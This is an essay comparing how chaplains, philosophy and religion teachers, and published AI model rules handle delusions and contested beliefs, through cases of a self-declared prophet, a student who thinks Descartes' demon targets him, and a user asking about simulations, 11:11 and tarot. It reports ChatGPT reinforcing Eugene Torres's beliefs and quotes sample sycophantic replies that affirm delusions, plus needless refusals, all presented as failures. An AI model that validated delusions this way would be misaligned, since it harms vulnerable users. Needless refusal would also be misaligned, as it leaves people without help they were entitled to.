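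Befriending seems to reduce delusions less than cognitive therapy does. *Is befriending a valuable intervention in schizophrenia?* summarises a trial in which 130 patients with lasting persecutory delusions received about 20 sessions of either cognitive therapy or befriending over six months. The therapy reduced the delusions significantly more. *Effectiveness of Psychological Intervention Methods* (2025), which combined 100 trials with a total of 7,036 patients, found that cognitive behavioural therapy was effective for delusions, while supportive psychotherapy did no better than usual care.

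These results are a good reason to stop fearing conversations about delusions, but they don't suggest that a few well-chosen questions will talk someone out of a delusion. Even trained therapists often can't do that in months.

### A patient who says he is a prophet

A retired bus driver is in hospital with a chest infection. When the chaplain stops at his bed, he tells her that God has made him a prophet and that he must go out tonight to warn the city.

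If a patient says God has sent him to the city as a prophet, a chaplain could answer, "Then it's an honour to meet you. What has God told you to say?" He would probably like her for it, but her question assumes that God has told him something. He now has a religious professional on his side, and when a nurse tries to stop him leaving, he will see the nurse as obstructing a prophet. The chaplain could also confirm his claim in a prayer, by thanking God for sending the city a prophet. She can sincerely pray that God will guide him and keep him safe without confirming it.

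A dismissive chaplain might tell the man, "You're not a prophet. You've got an infection and it's confusing you. Try to rest." She may be right about the infection, which can cause delirium, but she has not asked about tonight, and he is unlikely to bring it up again. *Motive-oriented therapeutic relationship building for patients diagnosed with schizophrenia* warns that directly disputing a delusion can threaten a patient's self-esteem, and being a prophet may be the best thing that has happened to this man in years. She is also guessing when she says he isn't a prophet, because some churches use that word for members who speak up in worship, and he may belong to one.

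When a patient says God has told him he is a prophet, a skilled chaplain might begin, "That sounds like an enormous thing to have happened. When did it start?" She acknowledges how much it matters to him without saying whether he is a prophet. He tells her it started on Sunday night and he has hardly slept since. She asks what being a prophet means to him, who else he has told, and what he is afraid will happen if he stays in bed. She learns that he hasn't been to church for 30 years and hasn't told his daughter. She waits until then to ask what made him sure the voice was God's, and whether he has ever wondered about another explanation. He says he did once, when the fever was bad. She says the doctor ought to hear about that, and doesn't press the point.

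The chaplain also asks about the buses and learns that he spent ten years training new drivers. *Motive-oriented therapeutic relationship building* recommends supporting the self-esteem of patients with grandiose delusions in every session, independently of the delusion. If she respects him as a man who taught others to do a responsible job, he has less to lose by doubting that he is a prophet.

Before she leaves, she asks him to wait until his daughter can come, and says she will tell the nurses about his plan. UKBHC expects chaplains to raise concerns immediately when they think someone is at risk, and accepts that safety can outweigh confidentiality.

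He could have answered the same questions differently, saying that he had slept well, that his congregation had called him a prophet for years, and that he hoped to be home by Sunday because it was his turn to speak. The chaplain would then have had no reason to mention delirium and could have offered to ring his pastor.

### "Do you believe me?"

Suppose that after 20 minutes the man asks the chaplain whether she believes him. "I can see how real this is for you" would be true, but he may well hear it as a yes, because people who don't believe a story like his usually say so sooner. He might leave the ward because he thinks she believes him. If he later learned that she had told the doctor he was probably delirious, he would have good reason to feel deceived.

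Patients do try to discuss their beliefs. *The Effect of an Educating versus Normalizing Approach on Treatment Motivation* summarises McCabe and colleagues' analysis of routine consultations, which found that psychiatrists avoided responding to patients' concerns about their beliefs and evaded their questions. A careful phrase about how real something feels can also be a way to avoid answering.

The professional rules allow a chaplain to be direct. UKBHC expects honesty and integrity, and wants chaplains to work "within the integrity of your worldview". A chaplain who gives her opinion when asked isn't imposing it, as long as she doesn't keep returning to it. She could say, "I believe you heard a voice, and I can see how it's affected your week. I'm not convinced that it was God, and I'd be worried if you left tonight."

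How firm she should be depends on what she thinks, because it would be a lie to say "I don't know" if she is sure he is mistaken, or a flat "no" if she can't tell. Some clinicians would still hold back at a first meeting, because a patient who feels rejected may stop talking, and the relationship may be what keeps him on the ward. That risk is a reason for her to choose her words carefully and start with the part of his story she believes, but not to let him go on thinking she agrees with the rest. She can ask why her opinion matters to him after she has given it, because asking instead of answering would be another evasion.

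### What an assistant lacks

An assistant can use much of the chaplain's method. It can ask what an experience meant to the user, reflect a feeling back without saying what caused it, explain how the user's tradition understands prophets, and answer direct questions plainly. It should also be clear about its role, as the codes require of chaplains, and tell a user who treats it as a priest or therapist that it is neither.

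But the method relies on other people. The Council on Collaboration expects chaplains to keep their judgment "through consultative interactions rather than through isolation", and UKBHC requires regular supervision. A chaplain who has partly come to believe a patient's claim to be a prophet can discuss it with a supervisor who has never met the patient. An assistant usually has only the conversation to go on, including whatever it has already conceded. A developer can run other software to catch dangerous replies, but this is a much narrower check than a colleague asking why a chaplain has spent so long with one patient.

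The chaplain could also see the fever chart and the untouched dinner, ring the daughter, and talk to the nurses. ASERVIC allows counsellors to use information from "other sources" than the client, but an assistant rarely has any. If a user writes that his pastor agrees with him, the assistant can't ask the pastor. It can urge the user to tell somebody, but it often can't find out whether he did.

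The most important difference may be how long the contact lasts. Hospitals can provide chaplains at night, and NHS England's guidelines for managers, *NHS chaplaincy* (2023), include a section on out-of-hours provision. But a chaplain's visit ends, and the patient then has time to sleep or talk to someone else. Patients in the befriending trial had about 20 sessions in six months, whereas Torres spent up to 16 hours a day with ChatGPT. An open question that helps in a half-hour visit can do harm when an assistant asks it 50 times in a night. Each time the user explains what the voice wants, he may add a detail, so that by morning his mission is much more elaborate, even though the assistant never said it was real. The assistant therefore has to stop asking exploratory questions sooner than a chaplain would, and give its own view without being asked.

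The trials of CBT tested therapists working with diagnosed patients, so they don't show that an assistant could treat a delusion. Software can be part of treatment, however. *A 6-month supported online program for the treatment of persecutory delusions* reports an early test of Feeling Safer, an online programme that patients use with a therapist's support. Among the 13 patients who gave final scores, the severity of the delusion fell by a median of 39%, though one patient didn't change and another got worse. *Efficacy of a 6-month supported online programme (Feeling Safer)* describes a planned randomised trial with 484 patients, in which peer-support workers, psychology graduates or CBT therapists will support those using the programme. People with persecutory delusions have an obvious reason to want help, which someone who is happy to believe he is a prophet may not have.

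If the bus driver typed the same story to an AI assistant at three in the morning, the assistant couldn't do what the chaplain did at his bedside. It could tell him it can see how much this matters to him, that nothing he has written shows that God has made him a prophet, and that he shouldn't leave the ward tonight. It could also ask him to press the call button and tell the nurse what he typed.

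## How teachers discuss contested beliefs

Philosophy teachers introduce strange beliefs themselves, whereas hospital chaplains wait for patients to bring them up. A philosophy teacher may ask a class to defend the view that the physical world doesn't exist, while a colleague in religious studies spends a month on what Jews, Christians and Muslims believe about prophets. Neither expects students to adopt the beliefs they study. Philosophers of education have argued for decades about when a teacher should try to persuade a class, when she should leave a question open, and whether she should say what she thinks.

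### Which questions to leave open

Michael Hand, a philosopher at the University of Birmingham, calls teaching directive when the teacher means to persuade students that a claim is true or false. A non-directive teacher tries only to help students understand the arguments on each side. In *Moral education in the community of inquiry*, Hand points out that the distinction doesn't depend on how much the teacher talks. A maths teacher who leads a class to a proof entirely by asking questions is still teaching directively, because she knows the answer and steers the class towards it.

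Hand's rule for choosing between the two is the epistemic criterion ("epistemic" means to do with knowledge). A teacher should treat a question as open when people can reasonably defend more than one answer to it. If evidence and argument settle the matter, she should teach the answer. On this rule she would try to persuade pupils that cheating is wrong, but leave them to make up their own minds about eating meat. Hand took the rule from an earlier philosopher, Robert Dearden, and it has several rivals:

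| Criterion | Teach a question as open when | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | People actually disagree about it | Some people deny that the earth is round |
| Political | The public values of a liberal democracy don't settle it | Diet is a private matter, but schools have good reason to encourage healthy eating |
| Politically authentic | It is a live issue in elections, courts or legislatures | It lets in positions that nobody can rationally defend |
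| Theoretic | Experts in the relevant fields disagree | People may disagree about who the experts are |

David Aldridge's *Reading Task*, a guide for students, explains Hand's objections to the first two. The American researchers Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy proposed the third to prepare students for the political arguments they would actually meet. The last comes from Anders and Shudak's *Criteria for Controversy* (2016). They also think a classroom controversy should matter in the students' own lives.

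In *When to teach for belief*, Tillson (2017) disputes both of Hand's reasons for his rule. The first is that if a teacher stays neutral about something the evidence has settled, students will learn that agreement matters more than evidence. Tillson agrees with Hand's critics Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith that students given a maths problem without the answer don't conclude that there isn't one. They assume the teacher wants them to find it. Hand's second reason is that when the evidence is inconclusive, a teacher can persuade students only by using something besides evidence, which is indoctrination. Tillson answers that a teacher could persuade them honestly, with good but inconclusive arguments.

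Tillson keeps the rule for what he calls momentous propositions, where being wrong or uninformed could do great harm. He imagines a smoker with lung cancer who asks why nobody told him that smoking causes it, and a doctor who replies, "You never asked." By the same reasoning, someone who wonders whether believing completely that he could fly would let him do it should hear that it wouldn't, even if the conversation is supposed to be about metaphysics.

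People also disagree about what is reasonable. Bertucio (2016), in *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion*, argues that modern moral debate has no shared standard for judging between positions, so in practice the majority of teachers, or the loudest, will decide which questions are open. Hand answered an earlier version of this objection by arguing that conscientious people have managed to agree on important questions in most areas of life. Bertucio doubts that this is true of abortion or euthanasia. The claim is no more believable for religion, where a devout teacher may think that God's existence is known, an atheist colleague may think that science has disproved it, and each would teach their own answer as settled. Hand (2025), in *Revisited*, surveys the objections of the past 17 years and still defends the criterion.

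### The neutral chair

A teacher who has decided to leave a question open must still decide how to handle the discussion. Kelly's *Discussing Controversial Issues* (1986) describes four stances. Under exclusive neutrality, teachers keep controversial subjects out of the classroom. Under exclusive partiality, they try to persuade students of one position and leave out or play down the others. Under neutral impartiality, they give every side a fair hearing and keep their own opinions to themselves. Under committed impartiality, which Kelly preferred, they give every side a fair hearing but also share their own views and invite students to criticise them.

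The best-known experiment in teachers withholding their views was the Humanities Curriculum Project, which began in Britain in 1967 under Lawrence Stenhouse. Pupils of about 14 to 16 discussed subjects such as war, poverty and relations between the sexes, with the teacher as a neutral chair. She supplied documents, protected minority opinions and did not use her authority to promote a view. Under this approach, called procedural neutrality, the teacher insists that pupils listen to one another and give reasons, and is neutral only about their conclusions. Living Democracy's *Managing controversial issues in the classroom* still recommends a similar role, the "impartial chairperson", when students are well informed and the discussion is evenly balanced.

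Critics say a neutral chair influences the class without admitting it. The Canadian education network EdCan, drawing on Kelly, notes that a teacher who never mentions her beliefs can steer a discussion through framing, emphasis and the choice of readings. Tillson calls smaller signals "micro-directivity", such as nodding at one comment, raising an eyebrow at another, or challenging one student but not the next. ChatGPT's early question to Eugene Torres about glitches similarly steered him.

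Teachers often reveal their political views in class without noticing. McAvoy (2017), in *Should Teachers Share Their Political Views in the Classroom?*, describes an economics teacher who remarks in passing that all the indicators show an improvement under President Obama, and that anyone who disagrees "doesn't know what they're talking about". The teacher probably thinks she is stating a fact. McAvoy and Hess call this "political seepage", and McAvoy cites research in which teachers who made such slips typically didn't remember them and believed they kept their politics out of class.

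In the 1970s, the philosopher Mary Warnock raised a different objection to Stenhouse's approach. She argued that pupils need to see how someone gets from evidence to a conclusion, and that a teacher who never reaches one can't show them. Gregory argues in *The Procedurally Directive Approach to Teaching Controversial Issues* that teachers should direct how students reason but leave the conclusions to them. Tillson thinks this expects too much of classroom discussion. He says that if a discussion among teenagers casts doubt on special relativity, the most likely explanation is that the physics is too hard for them.

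### Should teachers say what they think?

McAvoy distinguishes sharing a view from advocating it. A teacher shares a view when she makes clear that it is one among several, and advocates it when she tries to get students to adopt it. Correcting a student who denies the Holocaust is neither, because the teacher is dealing with a factual error. Tillson draws a similar distinction based on how a teacher phrases a belief. A teacher who says "I believe that Jesus is the son of God" mainly tells students something about herself, while one who says "Jesus is the son of God" asks them to accept it on her word. A teacher who says "We believe that Jesus is the son of God" goes further, because she tells students what they believe.

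Between 2005 and 2009, Hess and McAvoy collected the most useful evidence on disclosure. They followed 1,001 students in 35 classes at 21 high schools in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. The students filled in questionnaires before and after the course. The researchers observed lessons, interviewed teachers and 226 students, and telephoned several hundred students in two later rounds.

Of the 518 students who responded, 79% thought it was fine for social studies teachers to give their opinions in class, but they objected to teachers who pushed their views or preached. According to Hess and McAvoy's *Excerpts from The Political Classroom*, about 77% did not expect to adopt a teacher's view after hearing it, though 41% suspected that other students would. The 23% who thought they might be swayed were more likely to come from poorer families and to know little about politics.

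People's reports of their own independence are weak evidence, but Hess and McAvoy also found no sign that whole classes moved towards their teacher's ideology. In schools where nearly everyone shared the same politics, students and teachers already agreed, so there was little movement to detect. The study didn't randomly assign teachers to speak or keep quiet, so it can't show what would have happened if the teachers had done the opposite.

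Withholding opinions had advantages too. Students whose teachers didn't share their views said they had to think harder, and were more likely to feel responsible for taking part. *Creating a Political Classroom to Reduce Political Polarization* (Hedges, 2020) describes one such teacher, Mr. Kushner, whose students enjoyed not knowing where he stood because the subject seemed more open to investigation. But students mostly approved of whatever their own teacher did. In the first follow-up, 297 agreed with their teacher's policy, 12 disagreed and 23 weren't sure.

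Teachers are divided on whether to share their views. About half of those in Hess and McAvoy's study thought it was appropriate. In *Social Studies Teachers' Views on Committed Impartiality and Discussion*, most of 12 teachers in a rural American county rejected Kelly's advice and preferred to be impartial facilitators. Deirdre Kelly and Gabriella Minnes Brandes (2001), in *Shifting Out of "Neutral"*, found five positions on neutrality among 12 beginning teachers. Chambers (2018) argues that teachers should disclose their views because this avoids lying to students, covertly coercing them and treating them as too fragile to hear an opinion.

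The evidence seems to support letting teachers use their judgment, as McAvoy concludes. She adds that a teacher's opinion influences students less when they have spent weeks hearing competing ones. A user alone with an AI assistant has no classmates to disagree with it, and may know very little about the subject. An assistant that gives an opinion on simulation theory therefore has more reason than Mr. Kushner's colleagues to present the other side as well.

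### Describing a religion without judging it

Ninian Smart, who founded the religious studies department at Lancaster University in 1967, called his field's version of neutrality "methodological agnosticism". He thought scholars should set aside the question of whether a god exists and describe what the god means in its worshippers' lives. The sociologist Peter Berger had recommended "methodological atheism", in which scholars explain religion as a human product and leave gods out of the explanation. A scholar following Smart can write that a Hindu woman brings food to a statue of Krishna each morning and believes that he accepts it, without saying whether he does.

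This is explaining within a framework, and it requires more than a list of doctrines. A student should understand why the woman would be upset to miss a morning. Some philosophers have doubted that an outsider can understand a religion without believing it. Hand (2001) argued in *Is Religious Education possible?* that an outsider can.

The main criticism of Smart's method is that it leaves out the question believers care about most, which is whether their religion is true. A Muslim prays five times a day because she thinks God requires it, not because prayer is meaningful to Muslims. If there is no God, she is mistaken about something very important. British writers on religious education such as Andrew Wright and Philip Barnes have complained that lessons which never reach this question misrepresent religion. Tillson mentions Wright's worry that students will end up thinking Christianity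 is "true for" Christians and Islam "true for" Muslims, although the two religions contradict each other about who Jesus was.

The criticism is fair if the teacher never goes beyond description. Smart himself thought that education about religion should lead to questions of truth. Hand argues that some religious claims have enough support to deserve serious consideration, would make a practical difference to people's lives if true, and take some skill to assess. He concludes that schools should teach pupils to assess these claims without steering pupils to an answer. Cooling (2014), in *The Epistemic Criterion*, objects to using reason as the only test of whether such questions are open, but this dispute is more about why religion should be an open subject in class than whether it should be.

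A teacher can stop describing a belief without meaning to. In December 2015, a world religions class in Staunton, Virginia, had to copy an Islamic statement of faith as a calligraphy exercise. Anders and Shudak recount that parents accused the teacher of trying to convert Christian children, and that the county closed all its schools because of the outcry. Copying the statement didn't commit the students to believing it, but they were writing a declaration of faith rather than a description of one. A translation introduced with "Muslims profess that" would have taught them more about Islam.

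### Three questions

"Is the world simulated?" is an open question by both Hand's test and Anders and Shudak's, since philosophers who know the arguments well defend different answers. A teacher can present the simulation argument and its critics, and add that she doubts it. Some smaller questions within the topic are closed. If a student says that Bostrom proved we live in a simulation, the teacher should correct him, because Bostrom argued only that at least one of three things is true.

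A teacher can answer "Did Muhammad receive revelation?" from within Islam: Muslims believe that the angel Gabriel brought him the first verses of the Quran in a cave near Mecca in about 610. It is a fact that Muslims believe this, and a teacher can mark a student wrong for getting it wrong. A philosophy class could treat whether the angel came as an open question and discuss how far anyone can rely on testimony to a private event. Many Muslims and many atheists would say that the question isn't open at all. Dearden admitted that serious people can disagree about whether a question is controversial, and he had no good way to settle such cases. If a student asks the teacher directly whether Muhammad received revelation, she can say, "I'm not a Muslim, so I don't believe that he did, but you'll find very thoughtful people who do."

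"Was I chosen?" is a factual question about one person. Students can't study it as they study the other two, because the reading list has no arguments for or against a particular student having a mission. Any evidence would have to come from the student's own life, not from Bostrom's argument or a description of Islam. A description of Islam may count against the idea that the student was chosen, since mainstream Islam holds that Muhammad was the last of the prophets. Under the behavioural criterion, the question would be open as soon as the student and a classmate disagreed about it, which is a good reason to reject that criterion.

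The teacher can't prove that the student has no mission. But it is settled that the course has given him no reason to think he has one, so under Hand's rule she should teach that as settled.

### A seminar on Descartes

Suppose a university tutor is teaching the first of Descartes's *Meditations* (1641) to 12 first-year students. Descartes imagines that a powerful and cunning demon devotes all its energy to deceiving him, so that the sky, the earth and even his own hands are illusions. He uses the demon, which he doesn't believe in, to test whether any of his beliefs could survive such extreme doubt.

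The tutor asks whether anybody can prove that there is no demon. One student says that a good God wouldn't allow it, and another objects that Descartes hasn't yet shown that there is a God. A third says there is no point in worrying about a demon that nobody has evidence for. The tutor argues with each of them in turn. When they ask what she thinks, she says she leans towards the third student's view but that plenty of philosophers don't.

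Then Tom, who has said very little all term, says he thinks the demon is real, is trying to fool him in particular, and knows he has noticed. His phone went dead while he was reading the chapter, and two strangers on the bus used the same odd phrase.

"We haven't shown that there's no demon, and I'm happy to go on arguing about that," the tutor says. "But Descartes gives you no reason to think it's picked you." She asks the class who "I" is in the *Meditations*. One student says Descartes. Another says it's whoever is reading, so the demon is as much a problem for the other 11 students as it is for Tom. She then asks Tom how the bus ride would have gone if there were no demon. "The same, I suppose," he says, "since the demon's world is meant to look just like the real one."

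Tom has just given the reason his dead phone is not evidence of a demon. Descartes designed the scenario so that everything would seem the same with or without a demon, so a dead phone is equally likely either way and has a likelihood ratio of 1. Tom could insist that this demon kills phones, but that would be an ordinary claim about why the phone died, and a flat battery is a better explanation.

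The tutor led Tom to this point with questions, as Hand's maths teacher would, but she had already told him plainly what she thought. An assistant should also say plainly what it thinks, because a user alone at night might answer the question about the bus by saying that the strangers would have kept quiet, with no classmate there to object.

The tutor doesn't ask the class to debate whether the demon has picked Tom. *Living Democracy* suggests that a teacher can sometimes act as an "ally" and take the side of a weaker member of the group. That may help a shy student defend an unpopular opinion about taxes, but here it would mean arguing that a demon was pursuing Tom. She also avoids a reply that works well in another of McAvoy's examples. When a class that has studied gun laws for two weeks asks Mr. Ford for his opinion on banning assault rifles, he says, "That's for you to decide." If the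 tutor said this to Tom, he could reasonably take her to mean that the reading supported his belief and the alternative equally.

She also doesn't suggest in front of everyone that he is ill, since students try out ideas aloud and he may have been joking. She catches him at the door and asks, "Were you trying that out, or has it been bothering you?" He says he has hardly slept since Sunday and has stopped answering his sister's messages, because the demon could be writing them. He wants to go back to the argument about the bus, but she tells him that Descartes can wait and offers to walk with him to the student health centre and stay while he rings his sister. The following week, the rest of the class goes on to the second *Meditation*, which also discusses the demon.

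## What the published rules for AI models ask, applied to one conversation

Unlike the tutor in the Descartes seminar, who had to decide on the spot how to answer Tom, AI developers have to decide in advance, for users they will never meet. Some publish their decisions in a model specification, a document setting out how their models should behave. Anthropic published one for its Claude models in January 2026 and calls it a constitution. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Models sometimes fail to follow these documents. When OpenAI tested six of its own models, their compliance rates ranged from 72% to 89%.

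### What Anthropic asks of Claude

*The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the constitution's main passages on honesty. Anthropic wants Claude to be more honest than people usually expect one another to be, so Claude shouldn't tell even a white lie, such as saying it loves a present it dislikes. Anthropic also wants Claude to be calibrated, meaning it should show as much confidence as the evidence supports, even if an official scientific or government body disagrees. A calibrated model would sound unsure about whether the world is a simulation, but completely sure that jumping off a 19-storey building is deadly.

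Anthropic thinks honesty sometimes takes courage. It wants Claude to engage critically with speculative ideas instead of giving "empty validation", and it considers a deliberately vague answer dishonest if the purpose is to placate somebody. Claude may still choose its words kindly. In Anthropic's example, someone whose pet has died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done anything differently. Claude shouldn't just say no, but it can point out that things look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time, and that the person's grief reflects how much they cared.

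Claude can also say things that it doesn't put forward as true. The honesty rules cover sincere assertions, in which a speaker presents a claim as their own view, but not performative assertions, which both sides understand aren't the speaker's own view, such as a character's lines or a devil's advocate's arguments. Anthropic also accepts an accurate answer within "a framework whose presumption is clear from context". If a user asks what a tarot card means, Claude can explain the meaning without discussing whether tarot predicts anything. A religious studies teacher does the same when she explains what Krishna's worshippers believe.

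Anthropic doesn't regard refusing as automatically safe, because an unhelpful answer has costs too.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

The Model Spec is closer to a rulebook, with sample replies that OpenAI labels as compliant or as violations. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) ranks its rules by who can change them. Nobody in a conversation can change a root rule. Users and developers can explicitly switch off a user-level rule. Context alone can override a guideline, so a request for a realistic pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing.

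By default, the assistant should take an objective point of view and rely on evidence for factual questions. Where people hold several serious positions, it should give the strongest arguments for each and more space to those with more support. When it describes a less mainstream religious tradition, it should supply the cultural context and treat the group with respect. Under the guideline "No topic is off limits", it should never avoid a subject only because the subject is sensitive, since refusing is "itself a form of agenda". The rule against sycophancy means it shouldn't change the facts in an answer because the user has revealed which answer they want.

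Another rule, which matters in long conversations, is that the assistant's earlier messages have no authority and shouldn't affect how it interprets the Spec. If it told a user on Monday that he was a Breaker, that is no reason to treat him as one on Tuesday. Writing the rule down isn't enough, so OpenAI has to train the model to follow it.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an August 2026 update to the Model Spec that clarifies how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises", but they don't give the new wording. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when their instructions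 don't cover a situation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and in practice, so the examples from 2025 are probably still a fair guide to what OpenAI wants. Mowshowitz also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases.

### Five messages about a simulation

Suppose that Helen asks an assistant to explain the simulation argument. Under the guideline that no topic is off limits, the assistant should explain it. It would be refusing needlessly if it said it didn't discuss theories that might unsettle people, or if it opened with a helpline number. An affirming reply might be, "Bostrom proved that we're almost certainly simulated, and more people are waking up to it." This gets the argument wrong, and the remark about waking up invites Helen to think of herself as one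 of those people. A reply that meets the rules would say that Bostrom argued that at least one of three claims is true, explain the claims, and add that critics doubt whether a simulated brain would have experiences.

Helen might have asked how Bostrom proved that we live in a simulation, a question with a false premise. In an example from the 2025 Spec, a user begins, "So you know how the Earth is flat?" The approved reply mentions the scientific consensus and asks why the user brought it up, while a reply that opens with an apology and a lecture is a violation. If the user simply insists that the Earth is flat, the assistant repeats the consensus and says that it isn't there to persuade them. The assistant could correct Helen's premise in one sentence and then give the explanation she wanted.

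The point about simulated brains may lead her to ask whether the assistant is conscious. In the 2025 version of its published rules, OpenAI wanted the assistant to treat this as an open question and avoid a confident yes or no. Eugene Torres came to believe that he was corresponding with a sentient AI that needed his protection, so a careless yes could lead her to treat the assistant's consciousness as a second revelation.

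Helen's next message is "Do you think it's true?" The reply "Honestly, yes, and once you see it you can't unsee it" affirms the theory with far more confidence than the arguments support. The reply "As an AI, I don't have opinions" is harder to judge. In 2025 OpenAI approved almost exactly that answer to a user who asked whether the assistant believed in affirmative action. But affirmative action is a moral and political question, whereas the simulation hypothesis is a factual claim that present evidence can't settle. For such claims, OpenAI asked the model to express its uncertainty honestly, in everyday words, and to give percentages only if the user wants them. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that under the newer version of OpenAI's rules, the model can take a side when a user asks it to. Anthropic would count a non-committal answer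 as a breach of honesty if the aim was to avoid controversy.

The assistant could therefore say, "I doubt it, but I can't rule it out. A lot depends on whether a simulated brain would feel anything, and nobody knows." This answer follows mainly from the rule on calibration. Under the rule against sycophancy, Helen should get the same answer if she writes, "I'm certain it's true. Aren't you?"

If she concludes that nothing she does matters, the assistant can give her Chalmers's answer, that a simulated world is still real to the people in it. OpenAI has a similar rule for the model itself. The October 2026 Spec, as quoted by Mowshowitz, requires GPT to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when a task seems to be part of a simulation, unless somebody has explicitly told it otherwise. OpenAI presumably has software tests in mind, but this would have been good advice for Torres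 too.

Her third message is "I keep seeing 11:11. Is it a glitch?" She is now asking about her own life, though she hasn't claimed a role in anything. The closest example in the 2025 Spec is a user who writes, without seeming upset, that TV newscasters can read their thoughts. In the reply OpenAI labels a violation, the assistant agrees that the match is uncanny and asks whether it happens more at certain times or on certain channels. The question may do as much harm as the agreement, because any answer adds a detail to the belief. An assistant would make the same mistake with Helen if it told her repeated numbers are a classic glitch and asked when hers started.

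In the approved reply, the assistant says that our minds sometimes find meaningful patterns in coincidences. It also asks about times when the newscasters said nothing related to the user's thoughts, which is the right question because the misses count as well as the hits. But the assistant starts by granting that the user has noticed a strong link and ends by offering to explore "both sides", which seems too generous to a claim that is plainly false. OpenAI was firmer about the flat Earth. A better answer for Helen would be: "No, I don't think so. If you check the time a lot, you'll see 11:11 once or twice a week by chance, and it's an easy one to remember. Has it been bothering you?"

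Telling her that she might be ill would be a needless refusal, because many healthy people notice 11:11. Her answer to the last question could change that. In a second version of the newscaster example, the user is getting stressed and wants help listing reasons the newscasters might be targeting them. OpenAI finds "minor issues" with the reply about coincidences in this version, because it doesn't address the user's distress. The approved reply offers sympathy, gives no reasons for the targeting, explains that some people notice such things when they are under stress, and suggests talking to a clinician or someone the user trusts. The reply labelled a violation lists hidden microphones, cameras and satellites.

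Helen is curious, not distressed, and asks what a believer would say 11:11 means. Anthropic's provision about frameworks applies here, so the assistant can answer, "People who follow angel numbers, a New Age practice, often take 11:11 as a sign that spiritual guides are near or that something new is beginning. Other people just make a wish." It might add that believers differ, and that many Christians would see nothing in the number or would disapprove of looking for signs in it.

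"Your guides are telling you that you're on the right path" has almost the same content, but it affirms the belief because it speaks directly to Helen and no longer attributes the belief to the people who hold it. "Numerology has no scientific basis, so I can't help with that" refuses a question she didn't ask, since what 11:11 means to people who follow angel numbers is a matter of fact. OpenAI's rule about respect supports the same approach. Its example concerns the jirga, a traditional council of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The approved reply explains why communities value these councils and what critics object to, while the reply marked as a violation says that modern courts should probably replace them.

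### "Tell me I was sent"

Helen's fifth message is "Then tell me I was sent to wake the others." The assistant could affirm this by repeating it, or by replying, "They won't understand at first, so be patient with them," which assumes the mission is real. It could refuse needlessly by saying it can't continue the conversation. Under OpenAI's guidance on mental health, the assistant should never quit such a conversation, and ending this one would leave Helen alone with the idea.

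OpenAI's rule against lying is a user-level rule, so a user can explicitly tell the assistant to say something false, and Helen's message has the form of an instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, the assistant makes up government statistics for a satirical article, which OpenAI says isn't lying because the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. If Helen wants a line for a short story, the assistant can write it, but if she wants to hear the sentence because she would believe it, she does expect the truth.

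The guidance on delusions and mania, which OpenAI added in October 2025, covers that case. As the OpenAI release notes summarise it, the model should acknowledge feelings "without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas". Under Claude's constitution, the sentence would be a sincere assertion with no evidence behind it, so it would fail on calibration, and it would also be a clear case of empty validation. Both sets of rules allow something like this:

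"I'm not going to tell you that, because nothing you've told me shows that it's true. Neither the simulation argument nor 11:11 singles out any particular person. But you've gone from asking about a theory to asking about yourself, and I'd like to know why it matters tonight. Has something happened? Have you been sleeping?"

The question about sleep comes from another of OpenAI's examples. A user feels incredible after two nights awake, is getting "closer to universal truths", and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow to see the Northern Lights and "connect the final dots". In the violation, the assistant admires the user's energy and lists some flights, which helps the user act on these ideas even though the assistant makes no claim about universal truths. The approved reply mentions the lack of sleep and the impulsive decision, and encourages the user to rest and to talk to a professional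 or someone close. The example doesn't cover whether the assistant should look up the flights if the user asks again. Many healthy people fly to Iceland to see the Northern Lights, but this user's sleepless nights and urgency justify holding back.

This example also corrects a weakness in the newscaster pair. The assistant's response there depends mainly on the user's distress, and someone who believes they have a glorious mission may not feel any.

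Helen might object that the assistant is overruling her. In a passage of the 2026 Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI writes that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people, but one that privately decides what they "really" want is paternalistic. OpenAI wants the model to raise what the person may have overlooked and leave the decision to them. The assistant can do that here by giving Helen its own view and its reasons. She can go on believing that she was sent, but she can't say that the assistant confirmed it.

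### From a tarot card to a marriage

The same distinctions apply to tarot. If a user asks what the Tower means, the assistant can reply that tarot readers associate the card with sudden upheaval and the collapse of something built on a false foundation. Anthropic's provision directly covers this answer, and a paragraph about the lack of evidence for tarot would only distract from it. But an assistant that said "A great upheaval is coming for you" would be making a prediction.

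He then writes that he drew the card while thinking about his marriage, and asks how a reader would interpret that. Because he asked about readers, the assistant can still answer within the framework of tarot and say that many would look for a hidden problem that is about to come out. But he may be wondering whether his wife is having an affair, and could easily take the answer as evidence. It would help to add, "You can't learn from the card whether that's true of your wife." A tarot deck has 78 cards, and with a fair shuffle his chance of drawing the Tower was 1 in 78 whether she was faithful or not, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the draw isn't evidence either way.

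Finally he asks, "So is my marriage over?", which is no longer a question about tarot. Answering "The Tower is rarely wrong about these things" would affirm the card's power and give a verdict on the marriage, though one spouse isn't in the conversation. Refusing with "I can't discuss relationships" would be unnecessary. OpenAI's rules include a similar example that doesn't involve tarot, in which a user who isn't sure she likes her boyfriend any more asks whether to break up with him. In the reply marked as a violation, the assistant says yes and claims that even asking shows it is over. In the approved reply, it says that only she can decide and asks what has changed. The example is in a root-level section on supporting people's ties with the wider world, so neither the user nor a company running a tarot app could switch the rule off. The assistant could answer, "I don't know, and you can't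 find out from the card. What made you ask about your marriage tonight?"

### When the framework stops being clear

Anthropic's exception depends on context, and people can reasonably disagree about what the context makes clear. One rough test is to put "according to tarot readers" in front of the reply and see whether it still answers the question. The reply about the meaning of the Tower still does, but the reply about the marriage doesn't, because the user wants to know what will happen to him, not what tarot readers think.

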